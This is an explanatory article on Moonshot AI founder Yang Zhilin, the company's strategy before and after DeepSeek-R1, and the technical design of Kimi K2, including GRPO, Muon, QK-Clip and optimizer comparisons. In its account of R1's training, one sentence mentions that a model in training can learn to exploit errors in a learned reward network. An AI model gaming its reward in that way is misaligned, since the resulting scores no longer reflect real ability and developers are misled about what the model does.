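# Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI after DeepSeek-R1

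## Moonshot AI's strategy before DeepSeek-R1, 2023 to January 2025

Yang Zhilin (born 1992) is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the chatbot Kimi and its underlying language models. Through 2024 Moonshot was China's best-known AI start-up. In January 2025 its rival DeepSeek released a model called R1 and took that position. In the months that followed, Moonshot cut its advertising and began to publish its models for anyone to download. Some of what Moonshot did in 2025 was a response to R1, while some followed from judgements Yang had already made in public, so the dates matter for telling them apart.

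Yang graduated from Tsinghua University in 2015, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years, and worked at Google and Meta. He was first author of two widely cited papers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL let transformers, the standard design for language models, take more text into account, and XLNet offered an improved way to train language models. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, his doctoral adviser, told The Wire China that Yang could have gone to Stanford or MIT but had said he would always regret not starting a company. Yang founded Moonshot in March 2023 with Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, all from Tsinghua. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album.

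A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then build chat, reasoning and other abilities on the resulting base model. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well its attempts score. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, made this type of model well known. A long-context model can take in a very long input at once, such as a whole book. A company that releases open weights lets others download, run and modify a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Many sources call this "open source".

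### The plan of February 2024

Yang explained Moonshot's strategy in two long interviews, one with the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn on 21 February 2024 and one with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News on 29 February. Moonshot then had about 80 employees. Kimi, announced in October 2023, could accept 200,000 Chinese characters at a time. Yang regarded this capacity as the first step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general abilities of a person.

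Yang began his case for long context by counting the words that each generation of language technology could effectively use. In ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translation of the first interview, he gives about 5 for word2vec, about 20 for recurrent networks, several dozen for their successors, several thousand for transformers, and hundreds of thousands by early 2024. With a context of a billion tokens, he said, today's problems would no longer be problems. The figures fit his claim but don't establish it, because each new design also came with more data and computing power. In the same interview, Yang called scaling up those inputs the only thing that had worked in seventy or eighty years of AI research.

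Yang's second argument was an analogy with computers. Their memory was very small at first and grew by several orders of magnitude over the decades, and he expected models' context to grow in the same way. He added that long context was of little use unless the model could also recall details accurately and reason about them, which is why he always spoke of "lossless" long context.

Yang's third argument concerned the product. Developers usually adapt a model to a particular use by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. Yang thought fine-tuning might eventually disappear. A model with enough context could use a person's entire conversation history as a record of their preferences, giving each user a different assistant without further training. He believed the lasting value of an AI product lay in this kind of personalisation.

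Long context also gave Moonshot, a small company, a way to distinguish itself. Yang conceded that OpenAI led in pretraining after four or five years of investment, and he expected everyone else to converge on the same methods. He saw more room for companies to differ in abilities built on top of pretraining, such as long context, planning and tool use. He told Zhang that Moonshot had settled on long context in February or March 2023, as soon as it was founded.

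Yang wanted to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with the commercial philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He argued that a company indifferent to commercial value would struggle to make a great product. Many Chinese competitors were selling to businesses because the income was more certain, but Moonshot had chosen consumers from the start, and Kimi was the one product it put forward. Yang was not worried about finding a market within a year or two. He pointed to firms that had built customer-service dialogue systems before general language models made much of their work useless.

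Yang expected users to supply data as well as revenue. He told Overseas Unicorn that nearly every successful internet product had ended up relying on the scale of its user data, and that he believed AI would do the same. He said the image generator Midjourney already showed signs of this, and that a company that cared too little about its users might therefore never reach AGI. For language models, however, scaling the base model still brought far larger gains than user data did, and each new base model made much of the data from its predecessor's users obsolete. By Yang's account, then, a large audience in 2024 had limited value for research. It would become more valuable once user data mattered more, a shift he thought was certain but did not date.

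Yang told Zhang that open models were behind closed ones and would probably stay there, because talent and capital gathered around the closed ones. He thought it was most likely unreasonable for a company with a leading model to release it openly, though laggards might do so because they had little to lose. Moonshot kept its own models closed until 2025. Yang also put the chance that scaling would ultimately fail at about zero, but by scaling he meant more than bigger pretraining runs. He told Overseas Unicorn that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation would go to data the model had generated itself. That forecast, made seven months before o1, is the clearest sign in either interview of the change in direction he announced in November.

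### The growth campaign

In the same month as the interviews, Alibaba led a funding round of more than $1 billion, which valued Moonshot at about $2.5 billion and made it the most valuable of China's language-model start-ups. The Wire China, citing the Financial Times, puts Alibaba's share at $800 million. In all of 2023, Moonshot had raised nearly 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million. The company declined to comment on the Alibaba-led round at the time.

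Kimi's use first surged because of a technical improvement: in March 2024, Moonshot raised the input limit tenfold, to two million Chinese characters. Visits to the website and app quadrupled that month to 12.6 million, according to data from the tracking site AIcpb cited in TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s chatbot on course to catch Baidu’s ERNIE Bot* (2024). That put Kimi second in China, about 2.3 million visits behind Baidu's chatbot.

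Moonshot then advertised Kimi on a scale unusual for a start-up. *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that it spent 199 million yuan (about $27 million) on Kimi's advertising in October 2024. This was the sixteenth-highest total among all Chinese apps and roughly a sixth of what the leader, the shopping app Pinduoduo, spent that month. The article does not identify who compiled the figure, so it is best read as an outside estimate. *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads, report finds* (Jiang) cites data from the analytics firm AppGrowing, which estimated that Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, spent just over 500 million yuan on advertising in the whole third quarter. If both estimates are roughly right, Moonshot spent more on advertising Kimi in October than the entire industry had spent in an average month of the previous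 quarter.

Moonshot claimed that Kimi had more than 36 million monthly users across several platforms in October 2024. The research firm QuestMobile put the number at about 22 million in November, up from 4.6 million in June, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*. Part of the gap is probably due to QuestMobile measuring apps while Moonshot added its platforms together. By either count, Kimi was one of the largest chatbots in China, but ByteDance's Doubao was larger, growing from 27.5 million users in June to 56 million in November by QuestMobile's count.

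It is hard to say how much of Kimi's growth came from advertising, because the whole Chinese market for AI apps doubled between June and November. The commercial weakness is clearer, since Kimi had no paid plan and new users therefore brought in no subscription income. Sun (2024), in *Kimi Garners 36 Million MAUs*, noted doubts about whether a business with such high marketing costs could last. Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget* later reported that much of the discussion of Kimi outside the company had come to be about how it acquired users.

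### The briefing of 16 November 2024

On 16 November 2024, the first anniversary of Kimi's opening to the general public, Yang met the press to present a new mathematics model, k0-math. The company was in the news mainly because of a reported arbitration claim by investors in Yang's previous start-up, but he discussed only technology and products. Most of the recorded changes in Yang's thinking that DeepSeek did not prompt come from this session, which took place just over two months before R1 came out.

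Yang admitted that Moonshot had at first tried to develop several products at once, and said that cutting back had been a major lesson of the past year. He argued that more products need more people, and that a large team does deadly damage to innovation. A start-up running three projects at the same time, he said, turns into a big company and loses its advantages over one. Moonshot had kept the smallest staff among the leading Chinese model start-ups and the most computing chips per person, and Yang wanted to keep it that way.

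Yang dated the decision to concentrate on Kimi to somewhere between February and April 2024, in an exchange translated in KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*. The decision was based on a reading of the American market as well as Moonshot's own experience. Moonshot stopped updating two overseas products, the character-chat app Ohai and the video generator Noisee, only in September, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI’s Yang Zhilin Claims to Have Taken the Initiative*. Pandaily also relayed reports that several heads of overseas products had resigned and that more than ten people had left. Asked about start-up staff returning to big technology companies, Yang replied that Moonshot had not had the problem. Both accounts can be true, since at least two of those who left did so to found their own companies.

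The second change was a focus on user retention, the share of users who keep coming back, which Yang called the company's core task. He thought retention closely tracked the model's maturity, because people would stay once its reasoning was strong enough and the interaction rich enough. Kimi still had a long way to go on both. Asked what level of retention would satisfy him, he said that none ever would. On commercial growth, he gave priority to retention and to users who came on their own, at least until spending earned a positive return. This was in tension with Moonshot's advertising spending the month before, but Yang did not call the campaign a mistake and said that some marketing was necessary. Moonshot kept advertising until February 2025, so the briefing documents a higher priority on retention but no end to paid growth.

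The third was technical. Yang said pretraining had room for another half or full generation of models, which the leading companies would use up in 2025. After that, the main gains would come from reinforcement learning. He described AI as alternating between two conditions. From the first transformers to GPT-4, methods and data were adequate and the difficulty was adding computing power. Now high-quality text was running short, because two decades of the internet had produced only so much, and more computing power alone would no longer be enough. Reinforcement learning can get around the shortage because the model generates its own training data by attempting chains of thought. But something must judge which attempts are right, which Yang identified as the central difficulty. He expected a small amount of human labelling, perhaps a hundred examples, to help a great deal.

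He also thought the change would favour companies like his, a forecast in which he had an obvious interest. Pretraining might become unsustainable, he argued, if its budget rose from $1 billion to $10 billion and then to $100 billion in successive years. Spending on reinforcement learning would also need to grow, but from a much lower base, so ideas would matter more than computing power for a long time.

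Yang had called long text the first step of the moonshot. When a reporter asked where mathematics and deep reasoning belonged, he said they were the second step. In February he had given Zhang a different answer to nearly the same question, naming two milestones: a single architecture for text, images and video, and AI that keeps improving without human data. Reinforcement learning is one way to pursue that continued improvement. The single architecture had become a lower priority by November, when Yang said that Moonshot was testing several multimodal features internally but that thinking, more than interaction, set the upper limit of what AI could do.

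He presented k0-math as evidence. In Moonshot's own tests, the model beat o1-mini and o1-preview, the two versions of OpenAI's o1 then available to the public, on problems from three Chinese entrance examinations and on MATH, a set that includes introductory competition questions. On two harder sets of competition problems, OMNI-MATH and AIME, it reached 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best scores. In a demonstration, it tried eight or nine approaches to a competition question without success, then solved it by combining two or three of them.

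Moonshot openly acknowledged the model's faults. In a statement reported in Global Times' *Chinese AI start-up unveils latest reasoning model comparable to OpenAI o1 series* (2024), the company said the model struggled with geometry problems that are hard to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. It also reasoned too much about easy questions. Given 1+1, it looked for a trick, tried the sum with apples, and checked it again with hours before answering 2. Yang's short-term solution was to let users choose when to switch the model on. In the longer term, he wanted the model to determine how much reasoning a question needed.

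Moonshot released its next reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in January 2025, combining the first and second steps. Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning on images as well as text, and reported results matching o1's, including 77.5 on AIME. The company named longer context as one of the two main ingredients. Yang had wanted long context so that a model could retain information about its user, but k1.5 used the extra length for its own chain of thought.

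## The first half of 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's change of plan

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5. Both were reasoning models with scores close to those of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, had not paid to attract users, yet its app reached 35 million daily users within a few weeks, according to Pandaily. Moonshot had claimed 36 million monthly users for Kimi the previous October, after a costly advertising campaign.

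The exact gap between the two apps is uncertain. Pandaily put Kimi's daily users in the low tens of millions, which is hard to reconcile with QuestMobile's count of 22 million monthly users in November. A 2025 forum essay on Chinese AI, *fast-following the Moonshot*, put DeepSeek's daily users at 17 times Moonshot's, which would leave Kimi with about two million if DeepSeek had 35 million. Neither Pandaily nor the essay gives a source for its Kimi figure.

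### Two reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The base model is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of a model's many sub-networks work on each token. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time.

The team first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions written by people. Fixed rules scored each attempt. In mathematics, a program checked the final answer against the correct one, and in coding, it ran the model's program on a set of tests. The rules also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to score these tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit that network's errors.

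The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question. R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm gave each one an advantage, A = (r − m) / s, where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far the model can change at each step. GRPO saves memory and computation because it doesn't need the additional network, usually of similar size to the model, that the older standard algorithm uses to estimate the expected reward.

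Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. However, its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, and training on writing and other general tasks. The AIME score rose only to 79.8%, but the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model's answers suit users, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

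R1 confirmed Yang's technical view. He had told reporters in November that reinforcement learning would bring the next gains and that the main difficulty was judging the model's attempts. Guo and colleagues likewise concluded that progress depended more on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power than on large-scale human labelling. Like Moonshot's k0-math, R1 sometimes reasoned too long about easy questions.

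Apart from its use of images and longer context, Moonshot's method for k1.5 was similar. It too used no separate network to estimate rewards, and none of the elaborate search procedures that many researchers had thought necessary. Moonshot also transferred some of the benefit of long reasoning to a version that gave short answers. That version scored 60.8 on AIME and 94.6 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, well ahead of ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o.

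| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile | 96.3 | 94 |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Weights | Released | Not released |

Each company reported its own results, and the differences are small. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions across its two papers, so the gap of 2.3 percentage points is less than one question.

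The Chinese press covered k1.5 at first. The day after the release, Wallstreetcn's *Kimi hard against the full-blooded version o1 of multimodal* (2025) reported that k1.5 had reached the level of the full o1, and highlighted the training details Moonshot had disclosed. The interest did not last. On 19 February, zhangxinyue wrote that Moonshot had launched no new products in recent months, although it had released k1.5 only 30 days earlier.

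The clearest difference that might explain the gap in attention was that DeepSeek released R1's weights. Anyone could download R1, test DeepSeek's claims and build the model into a product. DeepSeek also released several smaller models distilled from R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs. Pandaily singled out cost too, because R1 was much cheaper to run than o1. The scores cannot explain the gap, and neither can the papers, since both companies published one.

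Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee attention. MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, released a large open model in January, shortly before R1, and The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding* (2025) names it beside Moonshot as a company overshadowed by DeepSeek. Unlike MiniMax's model, R1 was a reasoning model of o1's class, and unlike k1.5, it was open. It also followed DeepSeek-V3, which had already unsettled the Chinese industry in December.

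The open weights also gave Kimi more than one new competitor. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that Tencent was among the first large companies to put DeepSeek's model into its main consumer products. Baidu offered R1 through its search engine. People could now find a free reasoning model inside an app they already used. Moonshot had spent heavily to bring users to Kimi, and its larger rivals could now offer a reasoning model without training their own.

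### The advertising cut

On 18 February 2025, TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Slashes Marketing Budget Amid DeepSeek Competition* reported that Moonshot had sharply reduced its marketing. It had suspended advertising on several Android channels and stopped working with outside advertising platforms. Moonshot did not comment publicly, but Pandaily reported that the explanation inside the company was "external factors and internal strategic changes".

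Reporters gave two versions of the external factors behind the cut. TMTPost's first article linked it to growing competition from DeepSeek. A day later, zhangxinyue cited people familiar with the matter who said that Kimi was gaining enough users on its own to make advertising less necessary. This version is more flattering to Moonshot, but the same article attributes Kimi's new growth to the enthusiasm for AI products that followed DeepSeek's release.

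Competition is the stronger explanation for two reasons. First, by zhangxinyue's count, five of the six large-model start-ups that the Chinese press called the "Six Tigers" (Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI, but not StepFun) had recently reduced or paused their advertising. A rise in Kimi's traffic would not explain why the other four cut back. Second, the article described Moonshot's halt as temporary, but a Moonshot engineer wrote in July that the company had never resumed advertising, even though Kimi had become harder to find. In about half of China's app stores, a search for its name now put Kimi on the second page of results. Apple's store recommended ByteDance's Doubao, and Baidu promoted its own version of R1. If Moonshot had stopped advertising only because Kimi was growing without it, Kimi's lower visibility would have been a reason to start again.

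Money probably mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. News Minimalist's *Chinese AI start-ups are reshaping business strategies*, a summary of press reports from March, mentions cash-flow problems at Moonshot. Pandaily estimated that Moonshot had nearly 10 billion yuan in cash. It appears to have taken the 11 billion yuan the company had raised and subtracted the nearly $200 million that Alibaba had reportedly supplied as computing vouchers. It didn't subtract what Moonshot had spent since 2023, so the true figure was probably lower. At October's reported rate, a year of advertising would have cost about 2.4 billion yuan, a quarter of the estimate. The cut also brought Moonshot's spending into line with Yang's statement in November that retention came before paid growth.

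### The end of the K1 series

The best account of what happened inside Moonshot is a blog post by Justin Wong, whom KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China's next "DeepSeek moment"?* identifies as an algorithm engineer on Kimi. He published it in July 2025, just after Moonshot released its next large model, K2. The post's Chinese title, given in Kellogg's *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*, means roughly "After the release of Kimi K2: no longer just a chatbot". The passages on DeepSeek appear in English in *fast-following the Moonshot*.

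Wong wrote that many of Moonshot's staff were delighted by R1, though outsiders assumed they envied DeepSeek. R1 had shown that a strong model was the best marketing, and they regretted only that another company had proved it. At an internal meeting early in the year to reflect on what had gone wrong, Wong proposed some drastic measures, and Yang went further. Moonshot would release no more K1 models and would put its resources into basic algorithms and K2. Wong mentioned other changes but could not disclose them.

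This is one employee's recollection, published when K2 was already attracting praise and the decision looked good. Wong also said that the account included no inside knowledge of why Moonshot had advertised so heavily the year before. But a February report supports the main point. A source told the Chinese outlet Jiemian, whose story Pandaily relayed, that DeepSeek's success had spurred Moonshot on. The source said that after a review, the team had decided to concentrate on leading base models and might retrain its own. Wong and the source were probably describing the same review, in which case Moonshot had chosen its new direction about five months before K2 came out.

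Ending the K1 series was a bigger change than cutting advertising. Reasoning was the second step of Yang's plan, and k1.5 had nearly matched R1 on the main mathematics and coding tests, but Moonshot gave up the series to work on the base model underneath. One technical reason for doing so came from Guo and colleagues, who argued that base models already contain much of the potential for complex reasoning and that reinforcement learning brings it out. A better base model could therefore raise the limit for everything built on it.

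Some people urged Moonshot to abandon pretraining and build agent products, which use a model to carry out tasks through software tools. Wong thought most such products would fail as soon as the supplier withdrew the underlying model, and pointed to Windsurf, a coding tool that had lost much of its access to Anthropic's Claude. Jiemian's source said Moonshot had nevertheless chosen one application to develop, a research assistant like the Deep Research tool that OpenAI had released in February.

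The first public results came in February, when, according to The Korea Times, Moonshot released open work on model architecture and on optimizers, the algorithms that determine how a model's parameters change after each training step. The optimizer work, on a method called Muon, later became part of K2. Moonshot also published the weights of two smaller models, Kimi-VL and Kimi-Dev, before K2 was ready.

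### Changes at other Chinese developers

ETO's *DeepSeek energizes China's chipmakers* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, lists Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent among the competitors that revised their organisation after DeepSeek's rise. Grace Shao, an AI analyst, told The Korea Times that many Chinese start-ups had been turning to consumer apps before R1, hoping to make money as companies had in the mobile internet era. Kimi's advertising campaign fits that description. R1 made this approach harder to defend to investors. In March, Zhang (2025) reported a speech by Wu Shichun of the investment firm Plum Ventures, who said he had once expected the Six Tigers to pave the way for the big technology companies, but now even the big companies looked like stepping stones for DeepSeek.

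Two of the six largely stopped competing to build general base models, work that Moonshot had decided to do more of. 01.AI, founded by the former head of Google China, Kai-Fu Lee, set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business early in 2025, and several of its employees moved to Alibaba. It stopped pretraining and began selling services built on DeepSeek's models, according to Asia Tech Review's *China's AI giants change course after DeepSeek moment*. Baichuan turned to medicine, and in early March it dismissed the team that had served financial companies. By December, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax were among the start-ups still competing, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025).

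Many of those that stayed released more of their work openly, though not always because of R1. MiniMax published its language model MiniMax-Text-01 and a companion model for images after DeepSeek-V3 but before R1. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said that if he could start again he would have chosen open source from the first day. StepFun released two open models in February, one for video and one for speech. Zhipu had published weights for smaller models since 2023. In early March 2025 it released CogView-4, an open image generator, a day after announcing 1 billion yuan ($140 million) in new funding, and in July it released the weights of its leading language model, GLM-4.5.

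Alibaba had also been releasing open models since 2023, under the name Qwen, and it expanded the range after R1. By mid-2025, developers had published more than 113,000 models based on Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. By the site's own count, 27,000 were based on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek. Counting adaptations favours Qwen, which has many small versions that are cheap to modify. DeepSeek's influence on other companies still appears to have been much larger than its share of these adaptations.

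Baidu changed its policy the most. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued publicly against open models, and the company had kept its own closed for years. It made its chatbot free and then, at the end of June, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Tencent first used DeepSeek's work, then from May released more open models of its own, mainly for images, video and 3D. ByteDance remained selective, publishing some research models while it concentrated on Doubao.

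Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) found that nearly all leading Chinese models had moved to mixture-of-experts designs within a year of R1. Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification, became close to the default. DeepSeek was an obvious influence, but limited access to advanced chips also gave Chinese developers a reason to prefer designs that use less computation per token.

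### Moonshot in mid-2025

By the summer, Moonshot had raised no money since August 2024, and its next round, of about $500 million, came only towards the end of 2025. Staff were leaving, and the company had about 200 people. Competing was expensive even for start-ups that found new investors. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, according to Caixin Global. Moonshot had stopped paying for users and retired its line of reasoning models, and was now relying mainly on K2, which it released on 11 July.

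## Kimi K2 and Yang's case for base models and research efficiency

Yang explained the thinking behind K2 in a long podcast interview in July 2025 with Zhang Xiaojun, who had also interviewed him in February 2024. He started from the premise that high-quality text was growing too slowly to supply ever larger models, so models had to learn more from each token. He called this token efficiency.

Yang had described the same shortage in November 2024, and in July he still expected more computing power to go to reinforcement learning. He now added that a better optimizer could improve pretraining without new data. According to The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, he said that learning one piece of data with Muon, the optimizer Moonshot had adopted, was like learning two with Adam, the usual choice. Thirty trillion good tokens would then be equivalent to sixty trillion. The English wording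 is approximate because The AI Corner quotes a machine translation, in which "Claude" appears as "Cloud". ThakiCloud's *Yang Zhilin’s Vision*, another summary, gives 30 trillion tokens as the size of K2's training set, but Moonshot's technical report puts it at 15.5 trillion.

Yang also distinguished reasoning from acting. He compared a pure reasoning model to a brain in a vat, which thinks for a long time but has no contact with the world until it gives its answer. An agentic model searches, runs code and adjusts its next step based on the results. Both improve by using more tokens before they finish, but Yang thought they came from separate technical paths. He cited Anthropic's Claude as a very good agent but a less impressive reasoner. Developers had started with coding agents because tests show whether a program works. Yang compared coding to the fingertips of a hand, and wanted to build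 a general agent.

That adds a reason for ending the K1 series that is missing from Wong's account, because even a stronger K1 model would still have been a brain in a vat. But Yang gave this explanation only after K2 was finished. The source who described Moonshot's review in February had mentioned base models and one research assistant, so the emphasis on agents may have grown during the spring.

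### The design of K2

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by Bai, Bao and colleagues, including Yang, describes how Moonshot built the model. The design closely follows DeepSeek-V3, the mixture-of-experts model on which R1 was built. In most layers, both K2 and V3 send each token to 8 experts selected for it and one that every token uses. Moonshot increased the number of experts to choose from and halved the number of attention heads, the components that relate each token to the others.

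| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Estimated training operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The last row estimates the number of operations in training as 6 × active parameters × tokens, a standard approximation. Each active parameter needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct it. For K2 this gives 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. K2 therefore took roughly 8% less computation to train than V3, although it has about 50% more total parameters.

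Moonshot chose 384 experts after a series of small experiments in which Bai and colleagues kept the number of active experts at 8 and varied the total. More experts consistently lowered the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with K2's ratio of 48 total experts to each active one reached the same loss with about 13% less computation than a model with V3's ratio of 32. The experiments used up to about 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/3,000 of the number used for K2, so the saving at full scale is an extrapolation.

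Moonshot reduced the number of attention heads to suit agents, which accumulate long records of what they have done. Using 128 heads instead of 64 would have raised the computation needed to run K2 on a 128,000-token input by 83%. In Moonshot's tests, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

Moonshot also tried to get more from its training text by having a language model rephrase passages in different styles, then checking each version against the original. In one experiment, the team trained an early version of K2 on the same encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model scored 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rephrasing, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rephrasings. For the real training run, Moonshot rephrased each large collection at most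 twice. Some of the 15.5 trillion tokens therefore repeat the same information in new words.

The closest comparison with DeepSeek is between the base models, before any training in chat or tool use. K2 scored 35.3% on SimpleQA against V3's 26.5%, and 70.2% on the MATH problems against 61.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two were less than a point apart, and V3 was ahead on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. K2 was better overall and took slightly less computation to train, which supports Yang's case for research efficiency. But Moonshot had changed the data, the number of experts and the optimizer together, and it had seven more months, so the scores can't show how much Muon contributed.

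### Muon and QK-Clip

After each training step, an optimizer receives the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Adam and its common variant AdamW adjust every parameter separately, according to the recent average and typical size of its own gradient. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats a whole matrix of parameters together. Moonshot's version has four steps for each matrix W:

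1. Add the new gradient G to a fading sum of earlier gradients, M. In symbols, the new M is μM + G, where μ is a number below 1.
2. Even out M. A matrix combines several independent directions of change, each with its own strength, and a few strong ones can dominate. Muon keeps the directions but brings all the strengths close to 1. If M has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, both become about 1. A short series of matrix multiplications, the Newton–Schulz method, does this approximately and quickly.
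3. Multiply the result by 0.2 × √max(n, m), where n and m are the matrix's dimensions. Without this correction, large matrices would get smaller changes to each entry. With it, the changes are about as large as AdamW's.
4. Subtract the resulting matrix, O, from W, along with a small fraction of W itself: the new W is W − η(O + λW). The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the λ term, called weight decay, keeps the parameters from growing too large.

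*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) offers one theory of why this helps. It analyses a simplified model that must learn both common and rare items, and finds that Muon evens out progress between the two groups. In tests on small language models, Muon also improved learning of rare items. The theory fits Yang's interest in scarce data because a model that can learn a fact from fewer appearances learns more from the same text.

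Muon caused a new problem when Moonshot used it on large models. In attention, each token has a query and each earlier token has a key, and multiplying the two gives a score that determines how much the later token draws on the earlier one. With Muon, a few attention heads produced scores that grew rapidly. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest score passed 1,000. Scores that high often make the loss jump and sometimes ruin the whole training run.

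Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks each head's largest score after every step. If the score exceeds a limit, which Moonshot set at 100 for K2, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce that head's queries and keys. For example, if the largest score is 400, QK-Clip multiplies both sets of weights by √(100/400), or one half. Because the score is a product of queries and keys, it falls by a factor of four, to 100. QK-Clip doesn't change heads whose scores are within the limit.

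In the design K2 took from DeepSeek, part of each score depends on the tokens' positions, and all heads share the position key. Shrinking that key would affect every head, so QK-Clip makes an exception. It leaves the key unchanged and multiplies the head's position query by the full one quarter.

Moonshot calls the combination MuonClip. During K2's training, the largest scores soon reached 100 and stayed there, then fell on their own after about 30% of the steps. The loss curve has no sudden jumps over the 15.5 trillion tokens, which is strong evidence that the method solved the problem. According to The AI Corner, Yang recalled the instability appearing only at full scale, but the technical report documents it in the 53-billion-parameter model. Moonshot may have run that smaller test after seeing the problem in K2.

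### Tests of the claim that one token counts as two

Yang's factor of two comes from Moonshot's own *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (February 2025). Liu and colleagues added the weight decay and the size correction to the original Muon and reported about twice AdamW's efficiency. They also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released it (*MuonAll*, 2025). If Muon reaches a given loss with half the computation at the same model size, it also needs half the tokens. Bai and colleagues relied on these earlier experiments to compare Muon with AdamW.

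The strongest evidence against the figure came two months after K2. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including Muon, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately because many earlier studies had used poor settings for AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, optimizers like Muon trained the smallest models about 1.4 times as fast and the largest about 1.1 times as fast, so for the largest models one token would count as about 1.1.

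Wen and colleagues also questioned how far Moonshot's result applied. Liu and colleagues had tested only the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, which an influential 2022 study found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At eight times that amount, two other optimizers, Kron and Soap, did better than Muon. K2 was trained on about 475 tokens per active parameter, 24 times the Chinchilla amount, but only 15 per total parameter, which is less than the Chinchilla amount. The Chinchilla rule was made for models that use all their parameters on every token, so it isn't clear which count is right for K2.

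Batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, explains some of the disagreement. A study by Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimizers beat Muon, but Wen and colleagues noted that the study's most carefully tuned tests used batches of 0.1 million tokens or less, where Muon has little advantage. K2 used batches of 67 million tokens. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size, and it kept improving with larger batches while AdamW did not. These results are more relevant to K2 than tests on small models, though the runs used about a sixtieth of K2's computation.

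Muon also needs extra computation at each step. *Dion* (2025) discusses an estimate of 0.5% for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, but warns that this assumes no chip repeats another's work, and that Moonshot's implementation could not avoid such repetition. Wen and colleagues put the overhead below 10% with careful programming. An overhead near 10% would cancel most of a 1.1-times gain but little of a twofold gain.

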